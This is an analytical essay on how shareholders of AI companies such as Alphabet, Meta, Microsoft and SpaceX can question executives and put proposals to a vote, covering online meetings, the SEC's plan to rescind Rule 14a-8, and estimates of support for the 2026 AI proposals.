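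According to Schwartz-Ziv, Wong and Chen also found in a 2026 paper that companies with more shareholder proposals were more likely to meet online, and argued that they did so strategically. But the paper's title describes in-person meetings as a "governance response to shareholder scrutiny", which seems to suggest the opposite, so it would be unwise to rely on the paper as confirmation.

Yermack and Li found that politics mattered much more than either side had supposed. Companies with Democratic chief executives, or with headquarters in Democratic areas, were more likely to meet online before, during and after the pandemic. Republican chief executives were much more likely to return to physical meetings. The number of shareholder proposals, the vote on executives' pay and disagreement with ISS, a firm that advises investors how to vote, mattered far less. Yermack and Li also checked whether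 bad news followed online meetings, as their earlier research had found it did after meetings in remote places. They found no significant sign of this in share prices around later earnings announcements.

The studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods. Before 2020, moving a meeting online was unusual and could cause a dispute. Intel planned to do it in 2010, gave up when shareholders objected, and switched in 2016. A company already in trouble with its shareholders had good reason not to provoke them further. Since the pandemic, staying online has attracted little notice, so a company with many critics may find it easier to do. But even in the later period, the evidence that companies choose the format to avoid critics is weaker than the evidence that they restrict questions once they know the votes.

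### What investors learn

Important news should produce a large movement in a company's share price, so if online meetings are less informative, prices should move less around them. Researchers often measure this movement with the absolute abnormal return, which is how far the price moved relative to the market, whether up or down.

Brochet and colleagues compared market reactions on the day of the meeting and initially found no difference between the formats. But about 41% of the physical meetings had a live webcast or audiocast, so people could follow them without attending. When they excluded those meetings, they found that share prices moved about 0.2 percentage points more on the day of an online meeting than a physical one, while trading volume was no different. They took the larger price movements as some evidence that a bigger audience makes a meeting more informative, although they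 found no such effect at the companies that the pandemic forced online.

Schwartz-Ziv found the opposite by comparing the 30 trading days before each meeting with the 30 days from the meeting onwards. Daily price movements fell by 0.2 percentage points more around online meetings than around physical ones. Trading volume and the number of tweets about the company also fell more. Schwartz-Ziv argues that a single day is too short, since official vote counts and transcripts often appear several days later. The two formats also differed in similar ways on random days before the meeting and on the meeting day itself, which suggests that one-day comparisons pick up existing differences between companies.

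The longer window also has a weakness. Many companies first met online in spring 2020, when the 30 trading days before the meeting included some of the year's worst market turmoil. Prices would have moved less after those meetings whatever anyone said at them. Schwartz-Ziv also compared the same companies' post-meeting periods across years, adjusting for the stages of the pandemic, and still found smaller movements after online meetings. The turmoil is therefore probably not the whole explanation, but it could have inflated the main estimate.

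Trading volume is even harder to interpret. Schwartz-Ziv treats low volume after online meetings as a sign that investors learned little, but treats lower volume after meetings at which companies answered more questions as a sign that investors agreed about what they had learned. Low volume cannot be strong evidence for both. Price movements are a better guide, since they were larger after meetings with more questions and smaller after online meetings.

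Overall, the market evidence slightly supports the critics but does not settle the question. It also measures something narrower than accountability, because a company's reasons for releasing a model might matter a great deal to the public but hardly affect its share price.

### Earnings calls and private meetings

Another reply to the critics is that serious questioning happens elsewhere. Analysts question executives on earnings calls, and large investors talk to companies privately. Denny's said that 40 institutions owned about 85% of its shares and that it had an active dialogue with them. In its last five years of physical meetings, there was only one occasion when any of those 40 attended. Brochet and colleagues found fewer questions at companies where institutions owned more of the shares, which fits this account.

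A seven-minute annual meeting may therefore matter little to a large pension fund, but other shareholders have fewer options. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *How Are Shareholder Meetings Changing* (2025), which summarizes a review of 50 economies, notes that large institutions often engage with companies all year. For many other investors, the annual meeting is the most important place to influence a company on matters such as executive pay, sustainability and corporate ethics. Brochet and colleagues, who are otherwise sympathetic to online meetings, say it is generally small shareholders' only chance to deal directly with managers and directors.

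Some people have no alternative to the annual meeting, such as a campaigner who owns a few shares or a scientist who attends on a shareholder's behalf. They are also among the most likely to ask about a safety decision. An analyst whose job is to forecast profits has less reason to ask about such a decision unless it might affect revenue or lead to a lawsuit. A large investor might ask about it, but only in private. Earnings calls and private meetings therefore make up for a poor annual meeting mainly for those who already have the most influence.

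### Better meeting designs

Online meetings can make questions public. In 2020, Axon Enterprise, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, took questions through an open web page. Anyone could submit one, whether or not they owned shares, and everyone could see the full list and vote questions up or down. Axon could still decline to answer, but the audience would know which questions it had declined and how popular they were. In some respects this is more open than a microphone at a physical meeting, where people waiting in line may never get to speak and nobody learns what they wanted to ask.

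Other companies have offered some of this without a public board. The railway company CSX promised in 2019 to publish all appropriate questions with answers, including those it did not reach during the meeting. The drug maker Ultragenyx made a similar promise for every question it received. CSX decides which questions are appropriate, so it could still leave out hostile ones.

The United States could also stop companies from skipping the question session by making it compulsory, as Germany and Australia do. Companies could still choose the easiest questions, so the rule would work better if they also had to publish every question they received.

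A hybrid meeting lets shareholders speak at a microphone in person or attend online if they can't travel. It costs more than an online meeting, and only 4.2% of S&P 500 meetings used the format between September 2021 and June 2023. Cost may not be the only reason. Fortune (2021) listed potentially greater control over questions, public criticism and protests among the benefits of virtual meetings for companies. Canadian investors filed 18 proposals in 2024 and 2025 asking companies to choose hybrid over virtual-only meetings, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Eight passed, and most of the others won strong support.

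## Whether shareholders keep the right to put proposals to a vote

A shareholder proposal avoids several problems with questions at meetings. Once it is in the proxy statement, the company cannot skip it or soften its wording, and most shareholders vote on it before the meeting begins. In the United States, these advantages depend on Rule 14a-8, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to abolish in September 2026.

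The SEC adopted the first version of Rule 14a-8 in 1942. State law already let shareholders raise business at a meeting, but by then most of them voted by proxy instead of attending, according to Ising, Mueller and colleagues in *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*. The SEC's chairman complained to Congress in 1943 that a shareholder who stood up to speak could address only a pile of proxy forms. The rule put shareholders' proposals in the company's proxy statement, where those who didn't attend would read them.

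### How a proposal reaches the ballot

To file a proposal, a shareholder must have held enough stock for long enough. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2019) proposed three alternative thresholds. The version the SEC adopted requires holding $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. These waiting periods can delay proposals at newly listed companies. Someone who bought $5,000 of Anthropic stock on its debut in November 2026 could not file a proposal until November 2029.

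A qualifying shareholder may submit one proposal of up to 500 words. Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues explain in *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* that the company must print it unless one of thirteen grounds for exclusion applies. For example, the company may leave out a proposal that is misleading, that duplicates another, or that it has already substantially carried out. Safety proposals are most at risk from the "ordinary business" ground, since a company could argue that choosing when to release a model is everyday management. This helps explain why shareholders tend to request a report on a risk and seldom tell the company what to release.

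Companies can also exclude proposals on subjects that have repeatedly won little support. If a subject has been voted on three times within five years and won less than 25% in the latest vote, the company can keep it off the ballot for several years. At SpaceX, xAI's parent, shareholders other than Elon Musk have less than 18% of the votes, so if Musk opposed a safety proposal, the company could exclude it in this way after the third vote.

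A company that wants to exclude a proposal must file its reasons with the SEC at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement, and send the shareholder a copy. For decades, companies also asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, which said whether staff would object to the exclusion. The shareholder could also write to staff, and the company had to justify the exclusion. Staff usually answered in a few sentences. Only a court could make a binding decision, but most companies included the proposal if staff disagreed with them.

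Companies made more than 378 such requests in the 2025 season, when shareholders submitted more than 802 proposals, according to Ising and colleagues. SEC staff were therefore judging disputes over a large share of all proposals. The main advantage of this system for a small shareholder was that a letter to the SEC costs far less than a lawsuit.

### What happened when the staff withdrew

Microsoft was one of the first companies to act without a reply from SEC staff. In August 2025 it asked to exclude a proposal from John Chevedden, one of the two investors whose questions Schwartz-Ziv studied. Chevedden wanted an independent board chair. Satya Nadella is both chair and chief executive. The federal government shut down on 1 October before staff had replied, and Microsoft excluded the proposal anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan* (2025)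 called the move rare.

On 17 November 2025, SEC staff stopped giving views on whether companies could exclude shareholder proposals. The pause covers the season running to 30 September 2026, and staff attributed it to the backlog after the government shutdown, according to JD Supra's *SEC Announces Pause in Substantive No-Action Letter Responses to Rule 14a-8 Requests*. Staff would still give a view on whether state law allowed shareholders to vote on a subject. They would also send a "no-objection" letter to a company that declared it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, without checking that basis.

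SEC staff ended both remaining services on 14 August 2026. Keel, May and colleagues, in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, played down the practical effect of this second step because staff had never reviewed the company's argument before issuing a no-objection letter. Companies must still file their reasons for excluding a proposal, so outsiders can at least read them.

The argument over the rule's future now draws on the 2026 season. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said in a speech that the staff's withdrawal "did not create the chaos that many feared" (Katz, Tetelbaum and Braswell, *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*). He pointed out that shareholders had filed only six lawsuits over exclusions and that exclusion trends were in line with earlier years. Ising and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, say companies excluded fewer proposals than before.

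Companies cited ordinary business for 28% of exclusions, according to the investors' petition, which Sanford Lewis and others sent to the SEC in July 2026. This figure doesn't measure how many proposals companies left out, so it cannot show whether exclusions rose or fell.

In about 64% of those ordinary-business cases, or roughly 18% of all exclusions, earlier staff decisions had not clearly settled whether the company was entitled to exclude the proposal. Most of these proposals either reworded older ones or raised new subjects. The petitioners argue that AI proposals suffered because companies and shareholders had no staff guidance to apply. This is plausible, although the 64% covers new subjects of every kind, not only AI.

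Both sides also cite the six lawsuits. Atkins treats the number as a sign that companies and shareholders can manage without a referee. The petitioners say companies guessed which shareholders could afford to sue and excluded proposals from those they thought could not, while other companies printed proposals they might legitimately have left out. Steady totals are consistent with either account. Comparing exclusion rates for small and large shareholders would be a better test.

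The 2026 season also tested a smaller change than the one the SEC now proposes. Rule 14a-8 still required companies to print qualifying proposals, so shareholders could sue, and the fear of a lawsuit kept some companies cautious. Without the rule, shareholders would have no such federal duty to enforce. The season therefore provides some evidence that companies can manage without no-action letters for a year, but very little about what they would do without the rule.

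### The argument over abolishing the rule

On 16 September 2026, the SEC published a plan to leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026).

Atkins's main argument, in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026), is that Congress has never authorised the SEC to decide which subjects are fit for a shareholder vote. Atkins said that changing the ownership thresholds would not solve this, because the SEC would still be making judgements that belong to the states. Atkins denied trying to silence shareholders, and said that states would write their own rules, state courts would settle most disputes, and competition between states for companies would produce sensible frameworks. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) adds that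 the federal rule has held back the development of state law.

Atkins also objects to how people use the rule. In the 2026 season, one person was responsible for about 41% of the proposals that went to a vote, and only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority. Atkins called this the "tyranny of the minority". But a proposal can fall short of a majority and still have wide support, as Chevedden's often have.

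The petitioners reply that the Securities Exchange Act gives the SEC broad power to regulate proxy statements in the public interest and to protect investors. They note that the SEC affirmed its authority over proposals in rule-making from 1976 to 2022. The legal dispute is over whether making a company print a proposal regulates what shareholders learn before a vote, which is plainly the SEC's business, or what they may vote on, which states have traditionally regulated. The rule does some of both, so each side has some basis for its argument. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) cites experts who said litigation could pause the rescission.

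The petitioners warn of a patchwork of state laws and company bylaws that only expensive litigation could resolve. They also expect frustrated investors to vote against directors and pay packages more often. As You Sow (2026), which represents shareholders who file proposals, said the plan would end 83 years of federal enforcement of their right to raise concerns about corporate risk. ICCR called it an attack on shareholders' fundamental rights.

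The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, and puts no dollar value on any benefit the rule provides. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, cites research showing that companies' shares gained about 1.3% relative to the market when a governance proposal passed. That finding fairly challenges an analysis that puts a dollar value only on costs. But it is weak evidence of the value of safety reports, because their benefits may go mainly to people who own no shares.

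The comment period closed on 20 November. As of 1 December, the SEC had not held a final vote. McRitchie said the vote could come before the 2027 season and was urging supporters to ask Congress for oversight hearings first.

### What would remain under state law and company bylaws

Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting if state law and the company's bylaws allowed it. But the company would not have to include it in its proxy statement, and would already hold proxies for most of the votes.

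Shareholders currently have a way around this. If they send their own proxy materials to holders of enough shares to pass a proposal, the company must either put the proposal on its own proxy card or give up using other shareholders' proxies to vote on it. In 2024, two unions sent materials to holders of at least half of Warrior Met Coal's stock, and the company put all five of their proposals on its card.

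The SEC's plan would close this route. The company could vote the proxies it holds against a proposal not printed in its proxy statement, no matter how many shareholders the proponent had contacted. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) explains that the company would have to describe the proposal briefly, say how it meant to vote, and include a check box that lets each shareholder withhold that authority. One box could cover every such proposal. Atkins presents the box as a new power for shareholders, who currently cannot opt out. But a shareholder who overlooks it would give management their vote. The SEC's release lists the opposite default, under which shareholders would have to opt in, among the alternatives.

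Company bylaws could offer shareholders more by committing the company to print proposals that meet conditions it chooses. Ising and colleagues suggest objective conditions, such as significant ownership requirements. But boards can often change the bylaws without a shareholder vote, so a board could later tighten the conditions or remove the right.

Delaware law has not settled whether advisory proposals are a proper subject for shareholders at all. The state's Supreme Court ruled on a binding proposal in 2008, in a case between the software company CA and a union pension plan. It held that shareholders could vote on the proposed bylaw, but that adopting it would be illegal because it could force directors to act against their duties. A binding rule that barred a company from releasing models without an outside safety test might be illegal for the same reason.

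The Corporation Law Council's *White Paper and Discussion Draft* (2026), released on 9 November, proposes a Delaware law that would take effect only if the SEC abolishes its rule on shareholder proposals. Annual meetings of larger companies would have between one and three places for advisory proposals, with three at companies worth $100 billion or more. If there were too many proposals, the places would go to the proposals whose backers owned the most stock. The draft is open for comment for 60 days, and the state bar must approve any final version before recommending it to the legislature.

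This would apply to Anthropic, and to Alphabet and Meta, which have long been Delaware corporations. Safety proposals at these companies would compete for three places with proposals on every other subject. Campaigners who own little stock could still win a place by recruiting large investors. At Microsoft, which is a Washington State corporation, a Catholic religious order and 55 other shareholders with a combined stake of more than $300 million filed a proposal for the 2026 meeting, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

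Texas has become more restrictive. A 2025 law lets eligible companies accept proposals only from shareholders who have held at least $1 million or 3% of the company's voting stock for six months. These shareholders must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Among the six AI developers, the law matters most for xAI, because SpaceX is a Texas corporation. The other companies would have to move to Texas to use it.

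At a company with many small shareholders, contacting holders of 67% of the votes could be very expensive. At SpaceX it could be cheap, because Musk alone holds more than 80%. The main obstacle to getting a vote there would be the $1 million threshold, and Musk could vote down any proposal that met it. It is unclear how far Rule 14a-8 currently overrides state restrictions like these, and abolishing the rule would settle the question in the companies' favour.

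Investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" between states, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. Atkins expects this competition to improve the rules. The advocates' fear seems justified at founder-controlled companies, where the founder may have enough votes to approve a move to a state with rules more favorable to the founder, even if other shareholders object.

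### One shareholder's request for a safety report

Suppose a teacher has owned $5,000 of Alphabet's Class A shares for four years and wants the company to publish a report on how it decides that a model is safe to release. The teacher qualifies under Rule 14a-8 to submit a proposal of up to 500 words, with proof of ownership. If Alphabet prints the proposal, every voting shareholder receives it, at almost no cost to the teacher, and can vote for or against it on the company's proxy card. The result becomes public, but Alphabet may ignore it.

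If Alphabet instead decides that the subject is ordinary business, it must file its reasons. Until November 2025, the teacher could have replied and waited for SEC staff to give their view. Now the teacher must persuade Alphabet, pay for a lawsuit or give up.

Without the rule, the teacher would find it much harder to put a proposal to a vote with $5,000 of stock. Under the Delaware draft, the teacher would need allies with more stock than the backers of competing proposals. The $1 million minimum under Texas's thresholds is 200 times the teacher's stake. If Delaware passed no law and Alphabet's bylaws didn't provide for shareholder proposals, the teacher could try to raise the proposal at the meeting, but would have to pay to tell other shareholders about it.

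The check box could then make even a popular proposal look like a failure. Suppose 1,000 votes come in on the company's cards, 300 of them from shareholders who favour the report. Under Rule 14a-8, the proposal gets 30%. Under the SEC's plan, shareholders could not use the company's card to vote for an unprinted proposal. If the holders of only 150 of those 300 votes tick the box, management can cast the other 850 votes against the report, and the 150 are not cast either way. Recorded support would be zero unless people voted at the meeting or used a proxy card that the teacher had paid to send them.

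### Microsoft's promise to keep accepting proposals

Some of the rule's most effective defenders are conservatives. The National Legal and Policy Center, for example, asked Procter & Gamble, Microsoft and Oracle to preserve shareholders' access to the ballot. It filed the first of these proposals before a 1 May deadline, months before the SEC published its plan (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). Microsoft settled, and Holloway (2026) reported the agreement in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* on 23 September, a week after the SEC's announcement.

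At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, the National Legal and Policy Center used the rule to seek a report on the risks of using data improperly to train AI systems, according to its *NLPC Again Presses Microsoft to Increase AI Risk Transparency* (2025). In a proposal on the ballot for 8 December 2026, the religious investors ask whether customers such as armed forces are misusing Microsoft's AI and cloud services to violate human rights. The proposal won over 26% of the vote in 2025. Although the two groups probably agree on little else, both need the right to put proposals on the ballot.

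Microsoft's promise protects that access only briefly and only at Microsoft, and it may be hard to repeat elsewhere. Microsoft has one vote per share, so its board had to consider that a proposal to keep filing rights might pass. At Meta or SpaceX, the founder could vote such a proposal down, so the board would have much less reason to settle.

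## What votes and questions have achieved at listed AI companies

Shareholders of Meta and Alphabet voted on 20 shareholder proposals at the companies' 2026 meetings and passed none. Meta met on 27 May and Alphabet on 5 June, both online. Microsoft's shareholders had rejected all six proposals at their own online meeting on 5 December 2025. Nine of these 26 proposals were explicitly about AI.

At Alphabet and Meta, the founders could have defeated every proposal on their own. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, puts the founders' share of the votes at 52.9% at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. Their control may be why neither company tried hard to keep proposals off the ballot. Alphabet filed one notice of exclusion for 2026 and Meta filed none. Amazon, whose founder does not have a majority of the votes, filed seven,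 and none of those proposals went to a vote.

### What shareholders asked for and how Alphabet's board replied

The National Legal and Policy Center asked Alphabet for a yearly report on the risks of using data unethically to train AI, including the risks to "public welfare". It sought similar reports from Meta and Microsoft. Vancity Investment Management wanted an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do about falsehoods generated by AI. A Canadian church pension plan asked the board to make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, including risks to human rights. Another proposal concerned the water that AI development uses.

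The other AI proposal at Meta was for a data protection assessment of its chatbots. The other two at Microsoft concerned censorship by generative AI and the sale of AI tools to oil and gas producers. None of the nine proposals concerned how a company decides that a model is safe to release. The votes therefore show how much investors care about privacy, misinformation and the environment, but they provide much less evidence of investors' views on the most severe risks.

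Alphabet's board opposed all ten proposals on its ballot and printed its reasons. It answered the audit committee proposal by saying that the whole board oversees AI strategy and that the new Risk and Compliance Committee helps with AI risks "as needed". It said an outside assessment on misinformation was unnecessary because the company already tests its models, and reported that one internal team completed more than 350 adversarial exercises in 2025. It answered the training data proposal by saying that the company keeps auditable records of where the data for each model came from.

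These replies are more than most questioners get at a meeting, and every shareholder can read them before voting. But they mostly list policies the company chose to describe. In two of them, the board told shareholders about the AI Principles that Google published in 2018 without mentioning that Google had since weakened them. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to pursue weapons and certain surveillance uses.

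### Removing the founders' votes

A proposal for one vote per share won about 31% of the vote at Alphabet and 26% at Meta. It was the most popular proposal at each company, except for a vote on Meta's pay policy. Neither company publishes results by share class, so support among other shareholders can only be estimated.

Alphabet had 835,779,041 Class B shares with ten votes each and 5,823,665,113 Class A shares with one vote each. Class B carried 58.9% of the votes but made up only 6.9% of all shares, including the non-voting Class C. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company data supplier, assumed that Class B holders cast all their votes with the board, and subtracted those votes from the results. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the figures needed for the same calculation. Meta had 342,307,492 Class B shares present, also with ten votes each.

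The first step is to remove broker non-votes. These come from shares whose owners gave their broker no instructions, and they count towards attendance but not towards the result of a shareholder proposal.

| Proposal for one vote per share (votes in millions) | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| All votes represented | 12,950.9 | 5,181.5 |
| Broker non-votes | 580.5 | 212.9 |
| Votes counted on the proposal | 12,370.4 | 4,968.7 |
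| Votes in favour | 3,847 | 1,312.7 |
| Support among all votes counted | 31.1% | 26.4% |
| Votes from Class B shares | 8,357.8 | 3,423.1 |
| Votes counted from other shares | 4,012.6 | 1,545.6 |
| Estimated support among other shares | 95.9% | 84.9% |

The table follows Alphabet's rule of counting abstentions as votes not in favour. Glass Lewis leaves them out, so its figures are slightly higher, at 31.2% and 26.5%.

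The data supplier's method, which it called conservative, gives the highest possible estimate for Alphabet. If some Class B holders did not vote, or voted for the proposal, more of the opposition must have come from Class A. Directors and executive officers owned about 92% of Class B, and the holders of the other 8% may have voted differently. Removing just the directors' and officers' votes, which were 54.3% of the total, leaves support of about 82%, which is still overwhelming, though "near-unanimous" may overstate it.

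The estimate for Meta is more reliable because Mark Zuckerberg holds nearly all the Class B votes. In *Meta AGM Results*, corpgov subtracted 3,418,879,127 votes as his, which is 99.9% of the Class B votes present. Using that figure changes the estimate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Companies could make this arithmetic unnecessary by publishing results for each share class. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in a database of shareholder proposals, reproduces a proposal asking Meta to do this from 2027. The proposal won 20.1% of the total vote and about 65% of the vote excluding Class B shares.

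The founders' votes also protect directors and executives' pay. At Meta, John Elkann kept his seat when shareholders withheld only 17.3% of the votes for him, but this was about 56% of the votes outside Class B, assuming that Zuckerberg supported him. At Alphabet, shareholders approved executives' pay with 80.75% of the votes, but support outside Class B was only about 41%, or 49% if only directors' and officers' votes are removed. Alphabet holds this vote every three years, so shareholders cannot vote on pay again until 2029. The founders' votes would also be an obstacle for an outsider who blamed a director for a safety decision, even if most other shareholders agreed.

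### Most outside shareholders also rejected the AI proposals

The same calculation shows that the AI proposals would have failed even without founder control. The request about training data had the most support of any AI proposal at all three companies, but it fell well short of a majority at each.

| AI proposal | Votes in favour (millions) | Support among all votes counted | Estimated support among other shareholders |
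|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: use of data in AI | 1,511 | 12.2% | 32–38% |
| Alphabet: misinformation | 1,146 | 9.3% | 25–29% |
| Alphabet: AI in the audit committee's charter | 461 | 3.7% | 10–11% |
| Alphabet: water use | 185 | 1.5% | 4–5% |
| Meta: use of data in AI | 504 | 10.1% | 33% |
| Meta: chatbots and data protection | 328 | 6.6% | 21% |
| Microsoft: use of data in AI | 684 | 13.2% | No controlling founder |
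| Microsoft: AI for oil and gas | 448 | 8.6% | No controlling founder |
| Microsoft: censorship by AI | 36 | 0.7% | No controlling founder |

The lower estimates for Alphabet exclude only directors' and officers' votes, while the higher ones exclude all Class B votes. Microsoft (2025) published slightly higher percentages, such as 13.36% for the data proposal, because it excludes abstentions.

Outside shareholders therefore want equal votes far more than they want any of these AI measures. If every voting share at Alphabet and Meta had carried one vote, shareholders would probably have voted to keep that arrangement and still rejected every AI proposal. A future safety proposal could pass under equal voting, but someone would first have to persuade the large funds. BlackRock, the biggest disclosed outside holder at Alphabet, has 2.5% of all votes, which is nearly 9% of the votes counted outside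 Class B, so its decision can matter more than those of many thousands of individuals.

Glass Lewis suggests that investors will not override a board unless there is a clear problem and a sensible remedy, and that some may have thought audit committees were already too busy to take on AI. This fits the low vote for the church pension plan's proposal. Glass Lewis also claims that AI proposals did best when they raised broader questions of accountability, but that is harder to reconcile with the votes, since the proposal about the board's own responsibility was one of the least popular.

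Microsoft is a useful comparison because no founder's votes distort its published results. Only about 13% of its voters supported the data report, compared with about a third of outside voters at Meta and Alphabet. Investors may distrust those two companies more on privacy. The proposal at Alphabet listed past abuses, including a lawsuit over tracking people in private browsing mode. Investors may also find it easier to cast a protest vote when the founder is certain to defeat the proposal.

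The votes on human rights count against the second explanation, that investors are simply more willing to protest at founder-controlled companies. If that were so, Meta's proposal on human rights due diligence should have won more support than similar proposals at Microsoft. It won only 4.1%, or about 13% when Class B shares are excluded. At Microsoft, a request for a report on human rights due diligence won 26.34%, and one for a report on data operations in places with serious human rights abuses won 27.48%. However, the two due diligence proposals were not identical, and Meta's investors may have objected to the wording of theirs.

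The level of support for AI proposals also depends on whether human rights proposals that concern AI are counted. Religious investors put forward a due diligence proposal at Microsoft that asked, among other things, whether armed forces misuse its AI. It won twice as much support as any of the three proposals with AI in the title. Investors may respond better to an identifiable harm than to a request for general oversight.

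The most similar proposal at Alphabet did much worse, despite prominent backers. It asked for a report on how gaps in governance could let governments use Google's products for surveillance, censorship and targeting. According to Nolan, its supporters included more than 40 investors managing $1.15 trillion, as well as the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. They wanted to know whether Google can see how governments use its technology after a sale, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. The proposal won 6.0% of the vote, or between 16% and 19% of the vote among outside shareholders.

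The coalition had little voting power despite its size. Its members held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, roughly 0.05% of a company worth $4.4 trillion. They told Nolan before the meeting that they did not expect to win but hoped the pressure would lead to a review.

### Why support appears to be falling

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. In Alphabet's official results, a 2024 proposal for a human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising won 18.5% of the votes counted (Alphabet, 2024), and no AI proposal came close to that share in 2026.

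The fall in average support in 2026 does not necessarily mean that investors have lost interest in AI. Support for the data proposal barely changed between 2025 and 2026, going from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. But the number of AI proposals at the three companies reached double figures for the first time in 2026, and some of the other proposals were very unpopular. One asking Amazon to set up an AI advisory council for workers won 0.001% of the vote. The average would have fallen even if every investor had kept the same opinion of the older proposals. The larger drop from 2024 to 2025 is harder to explain from these figures.

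The low totals can let companies keep proposals off later ballots. Under Rule 14a-8, a company can exclude a subject that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if it won less than 15% the second time. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* expects the data proposal to be eligible again in 2027, but it applies the 15% threshold only after a third vote. The proposal has won about 12% twice, so Alphabet could already exclude it. The rule counts the founders' votes, so a company can exclude a subject that a third of its other shareholders support.

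### What SpaceX shareholders can do about xAI

Members of the public can reach xAI only through its parent, SpaceX. Elon Musk is expected to hold 82.4% of SpaceX's votes, which makes its annual meeting a weaker forum than Meta's. If SpaceX's other shareholders supported a proposal for a report on xAI's use of data at the same rate as Meta's, about 33%, and Musk opposed it, the proposal would get just under 6% of the votes, assuming everyone voted. After a second vote like that, SpaceX could exclude proposals on the subject.

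Federal holding periods also delay such a proposal. Investors who first bought stock at the June offering cannot file one before June 2027, and those with the smallest qualifying stakes must wait until June 2029. A worried outsider who buys a SpaceX share therefore mainly gets the chance to submit a question, which the company can ignore.

### Questions about AI safety

At Alphabet's 2019 meeting, which was held in person, Google employees confronted executives, including Sundar Pichai, then head of Google (Fortune, 2019). Larry Page, Alphabet's chief executive at the time, did not attend, and one shareholder called it "disgraceful" that shareholders could not address him even once a year. The employees and the shareholder could not outvote Page, but they could complain in front of everyone in the room.

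Many Google employees can no longer ask questions at the annual meeting through the stock they receive as pay, because Alphabet pays staff in Class C shares, whose owners can only watch the online meeting. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* presents one shareholder group's argument that this prevents employees from overseeing executives. It is also a significant loss for outsiders, since employees are the shareholders most likely to know which safety decision to ask about.

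At its 2026 meeting, Alphabet took questions only after the formal business and voting had ended, so the answers could not affect any vote. Shareholders with voting stock could submit questions in advance or during the meeting, and the company reserved the right to group and summarize related ones.

According to Barchart (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also used the meeting to describe four opportunities in AI, from better advertising to personal agents and new hardware. Shareholders had just considered two proposals, on the risks of Meta's chatbots and of its use of data, and they rejected both.

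The most detailed exchange on safety took place outside the annual meeting. On 12 November 2026, Alphabet held a call for investors about responsible AI and energy for data centres, and published the transcript as *Alphabet's AI Responsibility & Data Center Energy Strategy Call* (2026). Investors sent questions beforehand, and a member of the investor relations team read out 14, not counting two that asked the speakers to introduce their subjects. Attendees could only listen. Seven of the 14 questions were about AI, including four about how Alphabet controls risks as it develops and releases products.

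One question was who can delay a launch when staff raise safety objections, and how often this happens. David Bledin, a vice president responsible for trust and safety, said the people in charge of a product are accountable for launching it. If a severe risk remains after they have taken precautions, a committee of senior executives must review the decision. Bledin said delays caused by unresolved disputes are "pretty rare".

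This told the public something useful about who makes the decision. But Bledin gave no number or example, and nobody could ask for one. "Pretty rare" might mean that teams solve problems early, as Bledin suggested, or that reviewers seldom insist on a delay. A follow-up question about the last launch the committee stopped could have helped distinguish the two.

None of the questions read out was about military or government customers, although investors had spent the spring pressing Alphabet on that subject. Only Alphabet knows whether anyone submitted one, the same problem Schwartz-Ziv found at online annual meetings.

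### Whether defeated proposals change what companies do

A proposal can lose the vote and still have an effect if the company decides to act on it. The most promising example is the Risk and Compliance Committee that Alphabet created in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* argues that the proposal on AI oversight is the only one that could be said to have influenced the company, because Alphabet created the committee before the vote and then cited it as a reason to oppose the proposal.

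The order of events does not support this. The proposal refers to the committee's charter and to changes that Alphabet made in October 2025, so its backers must have written at least that version afterwards. They also objected to the changes, saying that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the formal duties of its board committees, where they had been since 2020. Removing them would be an unlikely response to shareholders who wanted more oversight of human rights.

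Alphabet may have created the new committee for other reasons. The proposal mentions the company's recent settlement with shareholders who had brought a derivative lawsuit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. Alphabet said it wanted closer attention to changing regulatory and operational risks. The committee met once in 2025, so there is little evidence yet of what difference it makes.

The proposal for a report on AI's water use won only 1.5% of the vote in June. In November, Google's head of energy told investors that the company was publishing more data on water use at individual data centres. She linked this to local opposition and communities' demands for openness, and did not mention the vote. The change most closely matched one of the least popular proposals, which suggests that pressure from outside the meeting mattered more than the vote.

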